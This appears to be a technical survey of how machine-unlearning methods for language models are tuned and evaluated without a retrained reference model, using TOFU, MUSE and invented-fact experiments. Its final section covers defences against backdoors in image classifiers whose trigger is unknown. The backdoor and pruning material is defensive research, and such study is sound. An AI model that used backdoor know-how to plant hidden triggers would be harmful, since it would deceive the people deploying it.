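Dorna and colleagues followed their own advice against tuning on oracle metrics when they compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Each method had to make a model with about 1 billion parameters forget 20 authors. They state a budget of 27 trials per method, though some of the grids they list are smaller.

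| Method | What it trains the model to do | Values searched | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | make larger errors on the forget set and smaller ones on the retain set | 5 learning rates, 4 retain weights | 20 |
| IdkNLL | answer "I don't know" about forgotten authors | 5 learning rates, 4 retain weights | 20 |
| IdkDPO | prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of β | 27 |
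| NPO | find the old answer less probable than the original model did | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of β | 27 |
| AltPO | prefer an invented but plausible answer | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of β | 27 |
| SimNPO | find the old answer less probable, without comparison to the original model | 3 learning rates, 2 values each of 3 other settings | 24 |
| UNDIAL | imitate its own predictions with the old answer made less likely | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of β | 27 |
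| RMU | scramble its internal representation of the forget set | 3 learning rates, 3 strengths, 3 layers | 27 |

The retain weight controls how much the retain set counts in training. The parameter β controls the strength of the method, but how it does so differs between methods.

To choose among the settings, Dorna and colleagues combined a forgetting score F (they call it the memorisation score, but higher values mean that the model remembers less) with a utility score U. The selection signal was the harmonic mean of the two:

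H(F, U) = 2FU / (F + U)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method cannot win by forgetting everything or by changing nothing.

F is the harmonic mean of four parts, each equal to 1 minus a measure of the information the model retains. One of these measures is extraction strength, 1 − k/|y|, where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. If the model needs 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, extraction strength is 0.7. The other measures are the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the true text before them, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and a version of the truth ratio. U combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers about forgotten authors are not gibberish.

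A deployer could compute all of this, and some of the measures are good at detecting knowledge. To test the measures, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the facts about the authors to be forgotten and 30 without. Extraction strength separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92, and the truth ratio with 0.95. Word overlap with the correct answer, a common and simpler measure, reached only 0.79. These measures can show that one model retains less of the data than another, but not what a model would score if it had never been trained on the data, so a deployer can't use them alone to decide when to stop unlearning.

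### Ranking with and without the retrained model

After picking one model per method, Dorna and colleagues computed a privacy score, which measures how closely each model resembles the retrained model under four membership attacks. Their main ranking uses the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. An appendix ranks the same models without the privacy score.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
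|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

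GradDiff comes last in the main ranking and first in the ranking without privacy. The appendix prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but that figure matches its three-part score. The table instead gives about 0.47, the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99. With either figure, the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, scores far below GradDiff. With 0.47, it also scores below five other methods.

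The forgetting score keeps rising after a model has forgotten as much as it should. The retrained model scores only 0.31 because it can guess parts of an answer it has never seen, such as common words and the usual form of a short biography. GradDiff's model scores 0.97 because it fails even at those parts. It behaves so unusually on the forgotten authors that a membership attack can identify them, which is why its privacy score is 0.003.

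SimNPO leads RMU by only 0.01 in the main ranking, which is too little to call SimNPO better from results on one small model and one benchmark. The contrast with GradDiff is much larger.

These results don't measure a selection gap, because both rankings contain the same eight unlearned models, and the signal used to select them ignored privacy. The comparison shows which methods rank higher when the final score leaves out the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues have released their unlearned models, so others could measure the gap by choosing each method's settings with and without the privacy score. The next section describes a controlled test of selection without the retrained model.

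A retrained model is a better standard for unlearning when the goal is privacy than when it is safety. A person who wants their records deleted has reason to worry if the unlearned model is conspicuously ignorant of them. But a developer who wants to remove knowledge about dangerous pathogens may not mind if the model ends up knowing less about them than one retrained without the relevant papers, as long as it stays useful for other work.

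### Equalising what the models keep

Wang and colleagues did not use a retrained model because they considered it too hard to obtain. To compare methods that damage the model to different degrees, they first brought all the models to about the same level of retention, since it is unclear which method is better when one model forgets more and another retains more.

They did this by mixing parameters. If θ₀ is the original model and θ the unlearned one, the mixture is

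(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 1 it is fully unlearned. For each method, a search finds the largest α at which the mixture keeps at least a set share of the original extraction strength on data outside the forget set. The share was 95 percent for Phi-1.5 and 90 percent for Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues then compared the mixtures by extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better. They used the same procedure to choose hyperparameters.

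Mixing takes little compute because it needs no further training, and retention changed smoothly with α. When Wang and colleagues tried to control retention through the hyperparameters, small changes had large effects, and the team often could not reach the level of retention it wanted.

The procedure changed the researchers' view of several methods. Before it was applied, plain gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect other knowledge, had pushed extraction strength to almost zero on all data, wanted and unwanted. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5 percent of the authors and keep most of its other knowledge, gradient ascent only lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.77 to 0.70, so it could remove very little without general damage. NPO, a newer method, reached 0.11. KL, an older method that adds to gradient ascent a penalty for changing predictions on other data, did slightly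 better at 0.10.

The best method still varied with the task. On Llama-2-7B, GradDiff had the lowest extraction strength when 1 or 10 percent of the authors had to be unlearned, and KL had the lowest at 5 percent. Retention was not quite equal either. In the 10 percent task, the mixtures kept between 0.70 and 0.79, compared with about 0.74 for exactly 90 percent of the original figure. Small differences between methods are therefore uncertain.

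Dorna and colleagues agree that extraction strength is a reliable measure of knowledge, and it also ranked first in their own tests. But they object to using it for everything. It does not detect gibberish in answers about forgotten topics and, unlike forget quality and privacy leakage, it does not penalise a model for forgetting too much. They also point out that nobody has settled which measures should guide tuning, or whether the final ranking should use different ones. They concede that their own comparison has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

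The first objection is the most serious. Fixing the level of retention limits the damage to the rest of the model, but within that limit, less memorization always counts as better. GradDiff could have won for the same reason it won the OpenUnlearning ranking without privacy. Wang and colleagues themselves describe assessing whether the influence of data is gone, without a retrained model, as an unresolved problem.

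Their method does have a practical advantage, because a deployer can deploy the mixture itself. The deployer decides how much loss of ability is acceptable and gets the strongest unlearning that this method and setting allow within that limit.

### Shared settings can reverse a ranking

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of selection by giving every method the same settings, which needs no oracle. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that this seemingly fair approach can produce opposite conclusions.

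Chew and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They scored each model by its average result on questions about retained concepts minus its average result on questions about forgotten ones. The questions used photographs and wordings that were not used in the unlearning. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat KL, which seemed to have no effect. When both used 0.00005, KL beat RMU by a wide margin. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks they surveyed, five used one setting for all methods.

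They then searched for the best setting of each method separately. Their selection signal had the same form as the final score, but they computed it on the examples used for unlearning, all of which a deployer would have. The best-ranked methods on two models were then GradDiff and SCRUB, both among the oldest of the nine. MANU, a recent method that had beaten GradDiff on an earlier benchmark, came sixth on one model and fifth on the other. The two benchmarks also use different data, so better tuning is only one possible explanation for MANU's lower ranking.

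Separate searches also have weaknesses. The selected learning rate was the highest one tried for five of the eight methods that use a learning rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and for six of the eight on Qwen3-VL-8B, so even higher rates might have scored better. KL ranked third on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a rate of 0.00005. On Qwen3-VL-8B, where the highest rate tried for KL was 0.00002, it removed almost nothing and ranked seventh. The difference between the models may explain the lower rank, but the narrower range of rates could too.

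GradDiff's success here also looks partly like excessive forgetting. After unlearning with GradDiff, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 0 percent of text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten concepts right. The published examples have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, since it got 69 percent right for retained concepts. It seems to have learned to avoid the correct answers about forgotten ones. A score that subtracts accuracy on forgotten concepts rewards this, both during tuning and in the final ranking.

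Chew and colleagues also found that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from original training. They ran NPO with identical settings on real landmarks, which the models already knew, and on invented landmarks, which they had taught the models by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the invented landmarks collapsed during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. A comparison of real and invented people gave the same result. TOFU and MUSE both insert their knowledge by fine-tuning, so a deployer who copies settings that work well there may find them too weak to remove what a model learned in its original training, even if the researchers chose those settings without an oracle.

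### Comparing many settings at once

Shkabrii and colleagues tried to avoid picking a single setting. They ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods, including their own, PINT, on eight tasks, seven of them drawn from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. For each method they plotted a frontier, the best utility that any setting reached at each level of forgetting. They justify this by citing Dorna and colleagues on how the selection criterion affects rankings, but did not test that effect themselves.

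Each curve's score is the area under it, with forgetting scaled from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target. On TOFU and MUSE, the target is the retrained model's level. Forgetting beyond the target adds nothing, so this score avoids the fault that put GradDiff first in the ranking without privacy. PINT had an average area of 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90.

A frontier shows what a method can do when its settings are chosen well. Each point is the best of many runs, judged by the same measures used in the final result. A deployer has to commit to one setting, and a good setting may be much easier to find for one method than for another with a similar frontier. The 2,400 runs took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end processors, which few deployers could devote to one deletion request.

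The result also depends on how one measures forgetting. Shkabrii and colleagues measured both word-for-word copying of the MUSE news articles and the ability to answer questions about them. PINT matched the retrained model on copying while keeping 91 percent of its utility, compared with 83 percent for gradient ascent and 68 percent for RMU. No method matched the retrained model on question answering while keeping more than two thirds of its utility. A deployer who tuned on copying alone could stop before question answering had fallen to the retrained model's level.

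In one experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could still recover forgotten words from a model's internal activations, which required a single setting per method. For each method, they chose the setting whose level of forgetting was closest to the retrained model's. This is selection with an oracle reference, which they state openly and applied to every method. The classifier recovered the fewest words after unlearning with PINT. The comparison is fair to the methods, but it does not show how they would rank if a deployer had chosen the settings without the retrained model.

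Sample answers from PINT at three strengths show what a deployer could learn without a retrained model. At the weak strength, the answers often still contained the facts the model was supposed to forget. At the strong one, the model mostly gave no answer. At the moderate one, many answers were fluent but false, much like the retrained model's, though some were gibberish. A deployer who compared these answers with the forget set could reject the weak setting and could probably see that the strong one had gone too far. Shkabrii and colleagues could choose among the settings in between by aiming for the retrained model's word overlap with the deleted answers, but a deployer does not have that target.

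## A controlled test of choosing unlearned models without the retrained model

A deployer without a retrained model needs some other way to decide how much unlearning is enough. Yang and Yeung tested several methods in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026). Their models were small enough to retrain, so they could check each choice against the retrained model afterwards. They also ran every test on the retrained model, because a test that it fails cannot be a fair test of unlearning.

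### Invented facts and 820 candidates

Yang and Yeung generated nonsense facts, each linking a subject to an object by some relation. One such fact might be "The Vorrel guild trades in ambrite." No model could have read these facts before or worked them out from general knowledge. They taught each model eight facts, four to forget later and four to keep, by continuing its training on a mix of these facts and Wikipedia text. This produced the injected model.

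They made the retrained model by starting again from the base model, which had not learned any of these facts, and repeating the same training without the four forget facts. The rest of the training data came in the same order as before.

They tested nine models from five open families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2), with five random seeds for each model. This gave 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells. In each cell they ran several unlearning methods at four settings each.

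| Method | What it does | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| KL reversion | trains the model to predict like the base model on the forget facts and like the injected model on retained material | 180 |
| Mask | switches off selected internal connections, with the same aim as KL reversion | 100 |
| Task vector | subtracts a multiple of the parameter change that learning only the forget facts produces | 180 |
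| Gradient ascent | raises the error on the forget facts while training on retained material | 180 |
| NPO | makes the forget facts less probable than they were for the injected model, while training on retained material | 180 |

The mask only works with some architectures, so a cell had either 16 or 20 candidates, and there were 820 in all.

The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters and the forget set contains only four facts, so the exact figures below may not carry over to large commercial models.

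### Log-loss and the never-learned level

Yang and Yeung measured what a model knows by its log-loss on the correct answer:

log-loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. A probability of 50 percent gives a log-loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. Each increase of one nat means the probability is about 2.7 times smaller. For longer answers, researchers usually average the loss over the tokens.

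A high log-loss on a forgotten fact is a good sign, but a deployer has to know how high it should be. Yang and Yeung therefore made 16 more nonsense facts of the same kind and never trained any model on them. The log-loss on these facts is the never-learned level. A deployer can compute it too, since inventing more facts takes almost no effort.

### Matching the retrained model on familiar wording

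Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely its predictions match the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to outputs sampled from the first. It is zero if their predictions are identical.

Yang and Yeung tested the candidates that this criterion rated as adequate by asking about the forget facts in new phrasings. The log-loss was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), a factor of about 17 in probability, so these models retained much of what they were supposed to have forgotten.

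The criterion uses the retrained model, so it relies on an oracle reference. It led to poor choices here because the researchers used it on questions with the same phrasings that the unlearning methods had trained on. A model can learn to respond to those phrasings as if it had never learned the facts. KL reversion trains for exactly this, and its candidates retained the facts when the wording changed.

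*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* shows that testing unlearning with only one wording of the answers can be misleading. After gradient ascent on the smallest TOFU task, a model's forget quality, written as the logarithm of the p-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03 when measured with paraphrased answers. With the original answers it was −31.05, and in the published examples the model still repeated those answers word for word. The researchers then had the unlearned and retrained models generate their own answers, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the other's answers. By that measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retrained model than it had been before unlearning.

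A deployer can guard against this without any oracle by keeping some phrasings out of the unlearning and testing only on those.

### Pass marks that the retrained model fails

Another way to do without a retrained model is to set fixed pass marks. Yang and Yeung tried a certificate with three requirements:

- The model passes a screen, described below, that compares the forget facts with the never-learned ones.
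- Its log-loss on the retained facts is at most 0.5 nats.
- It survives a round trip. The researchers teach the forget facts to the unlearned model again and measure the KL divergence between the result and the injected model, which may be at most 0.5.

The round trip is meant to detect damage to the rest of the model. If unlearning removed only the four facts, teaching them again should restore the injected model. If it also caused other damage, the retaught model should still differ from the injected one.

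The retrained model passed the screen in 43 of the 45 cells, but it met the mark for retained facts in only 11 and the mark for the round trip in 7. It met all three criteria in one cell.

The thresholds were too strict for these models. One required a log-loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, which means a probability of about 61 percent. The injected model's median was 1.20 nats, or about 30 percent. It had learned those facts only loosely, and it failed this threshold in 41 cells. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, although it had already learned the material, because further training changes a model's predictions even on familiar material. After only 15 steps, the difference was 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.12 for SmolLM2, and it grew with more steps. For OLMo-2 it was never below 1.4.

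Before this audit, Yang and Yeung wrote down what they would conclude from each possible result, and they followed that plan when they dropped the fixed marks. If no method passes such a certificate, that may not be evidence about the methods.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found the same weakness in membership inference attacks, where evaluators often treat an AUC near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting. They fine-tuned two small models on each of two benchmarks, then repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted records. On ArxivMIA, the retrained models' AUCs fell within the passing range that Gulati and Wunder had set in advance, 0.45 to 0.55. On BookMIA, the AUCs were 0.122 and 0.257, so models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records failed the test.

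The likely cause is the choice of unseen records for comparison. The deleted records came from texts that BookMIA labels as seen, and the comparison records from texts it labels as unseen. These labels reflect whether a text was probably in a model's original training data, but the deletion concerned later fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder drew comparison records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this check for only one of the two models, and after seeing the failure. A deployer who tuned a method towards 0.5 on the original comparison would have been aiming for a score that retraining does not produce.

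Gulati and Wunder recommend that an evaluator retrain a few times to find out whether a test works, and then use that test on methods that need less compute, instead of retraining for every deletion request. This makes the compute manageable for someone who fine-tunes models, but not for someone who wants to remove knowledge a model gained in its original training.

### How much two retrained models differ

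Retraining twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models, so it makes no sense to require an unlearned model to match a retrained one more closely than two retrained models match each other. To measure the difference, Yang and Yeung made three retrained models in one representative cell from each family. They compared the models' log-losses on individual forget facts under new phrasings and took the 90th percentile of the gaps as the family's tolerance, δ.

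The median tolerance was 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The lowest was 0.82 nats, and the highest, for Qwen2.5, was 2.92 nats, or a factor of about 19. These estimates are rough because there were only three retrained models per family.

The size of this noise depends on what researchers measure. For image classifiers, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that retrained models were usually more consistent than unlearned ones. They trained each classifier from 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. The retrained models' accuracy varied relatively little, but one unlearning method, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, gave very different results on different copies. The resulting models' accuracy on the forgotten class had an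 average variance equivalent to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The two studies don't conflict, because accuracy over many pictures is steadier than log-loss on single facts. The variation between copies also means that a setting tuned on one trained model may fail on one trained from a different seed.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the one that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They then unlearned that dataset with identical settings. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the refusal dataset had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. A deployer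 who copies a published number of steps could therefore remove far too much or far too little, depending on a training history they may not know.

Yu and colleagues also proved a limit for a simple case, linear regression with more parameters than data. Two models train on the same datasets in opposite orders, and gradient ascent then removes the same forget set from both. After enough steps t, the distance d between their predictions satisfies

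d ≥ c(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and on how the models differed at the start. The models move apart exponentially, so they cannot both end up close to the same retrained model. The theorem covers methods that use only the forget set. Four of the five methods in Yang and Yeung's study also train on retained material, so it does not rule them out. Yang and Yeung also avoided the problem of order in their comparison by keeping the same sequence when they retrained.

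### A screen built from facts the model never learned

The screen is the part of the certificate that the retrained model did pass. It checks whether a candidate treats the forget facts like facts it never learned, and it can be run without a retrained model.

The researchers first compute, for each of the four forget facts and the 16 never-learned ones,

Δ = log-loss of the candidate − log-loss of the base model

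They average Δ over phrasings kept out of the unlearning. Subtracting the base model's log-loss corrects for some made-up names being easier to predict than others. The four values for the forget facts should be scattered among the other 16 if the candidate has lost those facts, and should tend to be lower if it still holds them.

A Mann-Whitney test checks whether the forget facts' values are too low compared with those of the never-learned facts. It compares every forget fact with every never-learned fact, 64 pairs in all, counts how often the forget fact has the lower value, and converts that count into a p-value.

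Testing many candidates produces some false alarms, so the screen applies the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests. With K candidates and an overall error rate α, the screen rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most α/K.

This sets a minimum sample size. Suppose there are m forget facts and n never-learned ones. The clearest possible result is that all m forget facts rank below all n others. If the groups did not differ, every ranking would be equally likely, and only one in C(m + n, m) would look like this, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/C(m + n, m), and the screen can reject a candidate only if

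C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

In a cell with K = 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 400. With m = 4 and n = 4, the left-hand side is C(8, 4) = 70, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.014, above the required 0.0025. Every candidate would pass, including one that had forgotten nothing. With n = 16, the left-hand side is C(20, 4) = 4,845 and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0002. The screen can then reject a candidate when up to four of the 64 comparisons go the wrong way.

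The deletion request fixes m, but a deployer can raise n by inventing more facts. To remove one fact with 20 candidates, the deployer would need at least 399 never-learned facts, because C(n + 1, 1) is n + 1.

Yang and Yeung tested the screen on models whose true state they knew, with a set of phrasings not used in training, tuning or earlier tests. They scored the set only once. The screen rejected the injected model, which had all the facts, in all 45 cells, and accepted the retrained model, which had none, in 44. When Yang and Yeung blended the parameters of the two models, acceptance rose steadily as the blend approached the retrained model.

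The screen only detects too little forgetting, so a model that has forgotten far too much also passes, and a deployer needs a separate check for damage. A model can also pass if its knowledge has been deliberately suppressed rather than removed. The screen therefore suits honest attempts at unlearning but cannot protect against deliberate deception.

The screen also needs the base model. A company that has fine-tuned a public model on its own records can go back to the version it started from. But a developer who wants to remove dangerous biology knowledge that a model learned in its original training has no earlier version with the same language ability and without that knowledge. On a task like WMDP, the screen would need a substitute for the base model, and Yang and Yeung did not test one.

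### Recalibrated pass marks and the comparison of picks

After dropping the fixed marks, Yang and Yeung set new ones for each family, based on what retraining achieves. A candidate passes if it meets four conditions:

- It passes the screen.
- Its median Δ on the forget facts is within δ of the retrained model's.
- Its log-loss on the retained facts exceeds the injected model's by no more than δ, less a small margin for noise.
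- Its round-trip result exceeds the injected model's own by no more than δ, again less a margin.

A deployer could not apply these marks in full, because the condition on forgetting compares each candidate directly with the retrained model, and the tolerance and margins come from retraining several times.

Only 38 of the 820 candidates passed, and they came from 15 of the 45 cells. In the other 30 cells the procedure abstained, choosing no model. The mask did best, with 16 of its 100 candidates passing. About 4 percent of the candidates from the task vector, gradient ascent and NPO passed, and none from KL reversion did.

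Even the number of passing candidates, 38, depends heavily on the tolerance. Of these, 29 came from Qwen2.5, the family with the noisiest retraining. When the researchers applied the smallest family tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed, each in a different cell.

In the 15 cells where at least one model passed, Yang and Yeung compared three models: the one picked using the recalibrated marks, the one picked using the old fixed marks, and the one closest to the retrained model on trained phrasings. Lower values are better in every column.

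| How the model was picked | Distance from the retrained model on forget facts, new phrasings (nats) | Damage to retained facts | Round-trip damage | KL divergence from the retrained model, trained phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated marks | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.56 |
| Fixed marks | 3.30 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 2.10 |
| Closest on trained phrasings | 5.17 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

The difference between 5.17 and 0.80 nats is large, but Yang and Yeung warn that the comparison is partly circular. The recalibrated marks admit only models close to the retrained one on new phrasings, and the first column measures that same closeness. They say a fair comparison would require picking one model per cell and then scoring it on a fresh set of questions. Restricting the comparison to cells where the recalibrated marks found a model also favours those marks.

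The figure of 5.17 does not have this problem, because the usual criterion never used the new phrasings. It is good evidence that a model can match closely on the trained wording and still keep much of the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. The figure of 0.80 shows that, in these 15 cells, the candidates included a model about as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model would have been.

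Both picks used the retrained model, so neither figure is a selection gap between an oracle and a deployer. The fixed marks did not use it, so their pick is the closest in the table to a deployer's choice. That pick was 3.30 nats from the retrained model on new phrasings, closer than the oracle's pick on trained phrasings but about 2.5 nats further away than the recalibrated pick. The 2.5-nat difference roughly indicates what a deployer might lose, with the same circularity as before.

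### When a deployer can know how much forgetting is enough

The never-learned level is useful only if the retrained model would treat the forgotten facts like facts it had never learned. Yang and Yeung proved a theorem about when a deployer can find the right level.

Let w be a situation, consisting of the data, the injected model and the corresponding retrained model. For each candidate a, let q_a(w) be its log-loss on the forgotten facts and r_a(w) its round-trip result. Let the threshold τ*(w) be the retrained model's log-loss on the forgotten facts. A candidate is adequate if q_a(w) ≥ τ*(w) and its overall distance from the retrained model is at most some ε.

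A deployer sees neither τ* nor the retrained model. They see

X(w) = (all the q_a(w), ν_w, all the r_a(w))

where ν_w is the distribution of the injected model's log-losses on never-learned facts. The theorem says that a rule based only on X can pick an adequate candidate in every situation if and only if X determines the threshold, that is, if there is a function g with τ*(w) = g(X(w)) for every w.

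The proof relies on two assumptions. The first, residual soundness, is that some candidates reach the threshold and that, of these, the one with the best round-trip result is close enough to the retrained model. The second, threshold separation, is that if two situations look the same to the deployer but have different thresholds, no candidate is adequate in both.

If g exists, the deployer computes the threshold from X, discards every candidate below it, and picks the remaining candidate with the best round-trip result. That candidate is adequate by residual soundness.

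If g does not exist, some two situations w and w′ have X(w) = X(w′) but different thresholds. Any rule that uses only X picks the same candidate in both. By threshold separation, that candidate is inadequate in at least one of them, so no such rule can always succeed.

Both assumptions are strong, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge. Threshold separation may fail if two thresholds differ only slightly, because one candidate could then be adequate for both, and a deployer might choose well without knowing the exact threshold. The theorem also assumes that the deployer knows the distributions exactly, and it covers only rules based on X. Someone who can inspect the model's internals or knows how it was trained has information beyond X.

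For nonsense facts, the deployer can use the average of the never-learned level ν_w as the threshold τ*. The retained data contains no information about a forgotten fact, so that fact should be about as surprising to the retrained model as any other fact the model never learned.

This fails if a model can infer the forgotten facts from the retained data. Suppose two deployers see the same X, including a never-learned level of 8 nats. For the first, the retrained model would also have a log-loss of 8 nats on the forgotten facts. For the second, it would have a log-loss of 1 nat because it could infer the facts from the retained text. The first deployer should demand far more forgetting than the second, but neither can tell from X which case they are in.

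### Why the rule fails on TOFU

TOFU, with its 200 invented authors, is a case of this kind. Yang and Yeung ran the same procedure on the model Phi-1.5 with 20 authors to forget, and used the retrained model that comes with the benchmark. The retrained model's log-loss was only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, although it had not been trained on them, and about 8 nats on new questions of the same type.

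No candidate's log-loss came near the target of 8 nats, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three repetitions. More data would not have helped, because 40 forgotten and 40 never-learned items were already plenty for the test. The target was too high even for the retrained model, whose log-loss is far below it, so retraining would also look like a failure to forget.

The answers in TOFU are predictable because one language model wrote all the biographies in a similar style. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence of this in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*. They asked models about the forgotten authors, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed specific information that nobody could guess from the question alone. The model trained on all the authors revealed such information in 98.25 percent of replies,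 and the retrained model still did so in 23.75 percent.

In one of their examples, the question is what inspiration a fictitious writer drew from his home city, Baku. The true answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. The retrained model, which had not been trained on this question and answer, replied that his books reflect the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere.

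Kim and colleagues conclude that a deployer should aim to stop the model revealing the information, even if a retrained model would reveal it. With that goal, the deployer no longer needs to know τ*. But avoiding even the obvious guesses can reveal that something was deleted, as it did for GradDiff.

Yang and Yeung also looked for a way to tell in advance which kind of case a deployer has. They define headroom as the retrained model's log-loss on the forgotten facts minus the injected model's. Headroom is large if only the forget set could have taught the facts, and close to zero if the retained data reveal them. To estimate headroom without retraining, they put the retained text that supports a fact into the base model's prompt, measured the base model's log-loss on the fact, and subtracted the injected model's.

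The researchers tested this estimate on nonsense facts that a model could infer to varying degrees from chains of aliases in the retained text. Over 25 runs, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true headroom and was off by 1.7 nats on average. It did not predict how good the selected model would be, so it can only help a deployer decide whether to trust the never-learned level. The deployer also has to find the retained text from which a fact can be inferred. That was easy here because the researchers wrote the chains themselves, but in a collection like TOFU the clue is a style shared by thousands of answers, so there may be no single passage to put in the prompt.

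## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a model that may contain a backdoor can measure its clean accuracy using ordinary labelled inputs, but measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

A good backdoor leaves a model's ordinary behaviour as it was, so clean accuracy alone is almost no help in detecting it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The triggers worked 99.1 percent of the time on average, yet clean accuracy averaged 94.6 percent, half a point below that of a classifier with no backdoor.

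*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender who has the model's parameters and a small set of clean images, but no images that contain the trigger. Many people are in roughly that position. In an industry survey the paper cites, 48.1 percent of participants used parameters from third parties.

### Settings that clean accuracy leaves open

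Fine-pruning, one of the first defences (2018), comes with a rule that a deployer can follow. The defender runs clean images through the network and records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds. A filter is a small group of parameters that detects one visual pattern. Filters that respond weakly to clean images may serve only the backdoor. The defender removes filters, starting with the weakest, until accuracy on held-out clean images drops below a chosen limit, and then fine-tunes the network on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy.

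This stopping rule is a deployable signal, like the cautious rule in the first section's invented example, where the deployer chose the strongest setting within the accuracy limit. It works if the backdoor's filters are among the least active, but Dunnett and colleagues doubt that these filters are always so easy to separate from the rest. They point to measurements published with a later pruning method, CLP, in which most filters responded to the trigger at least slightly and did not form two separate groups. A defender then has no obvious point at which to stop pruning, and accuracy on clean images does not show how much of the backdoor remains.

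Other pruning methods use a threshold instead. BNP gives each filter a score for how far its activations on clean images differ from the statistics that the network stored during training, which included the poisoned images. In each layer, it prunes filters by comparing their scores with

τ = K̄ + λs

where K̄ is the layer's average score, s is the standard deviation and λ is a number that the defender chooses. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 16 percent of the filters would exceed the threshold at λ = 1, but only about 0.1 percent at λ = 3. Nothing in the formula tells the defender which is right for a given model.

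| Method | What it does | Settings the defender must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | removes filters that respond least to clean images | the accuracy limit |
| BNP | removes filters whose activations differ from the stored statistics | λ in the threshold |
| ANP | removes filters that cause errors when their parameters change slightly | size of the change, balance between two training goals, pruning threshold |
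| AWM | learns how far to weaken each filter, using altered images | weights of three training goals |
| MM-BD | caps unusually large activations | strength of the cap |
| FST | resets the last layer and trains it away from its old values | strength of that push, learning rate |

Dunnett and colleagues describe eight pruning methods but give a stopping rule based on accuracy only for fine-pruning. For the other seven, they name the settings but do not say how to choose them. Their description does not show how the methods' inventors chose the values they used.

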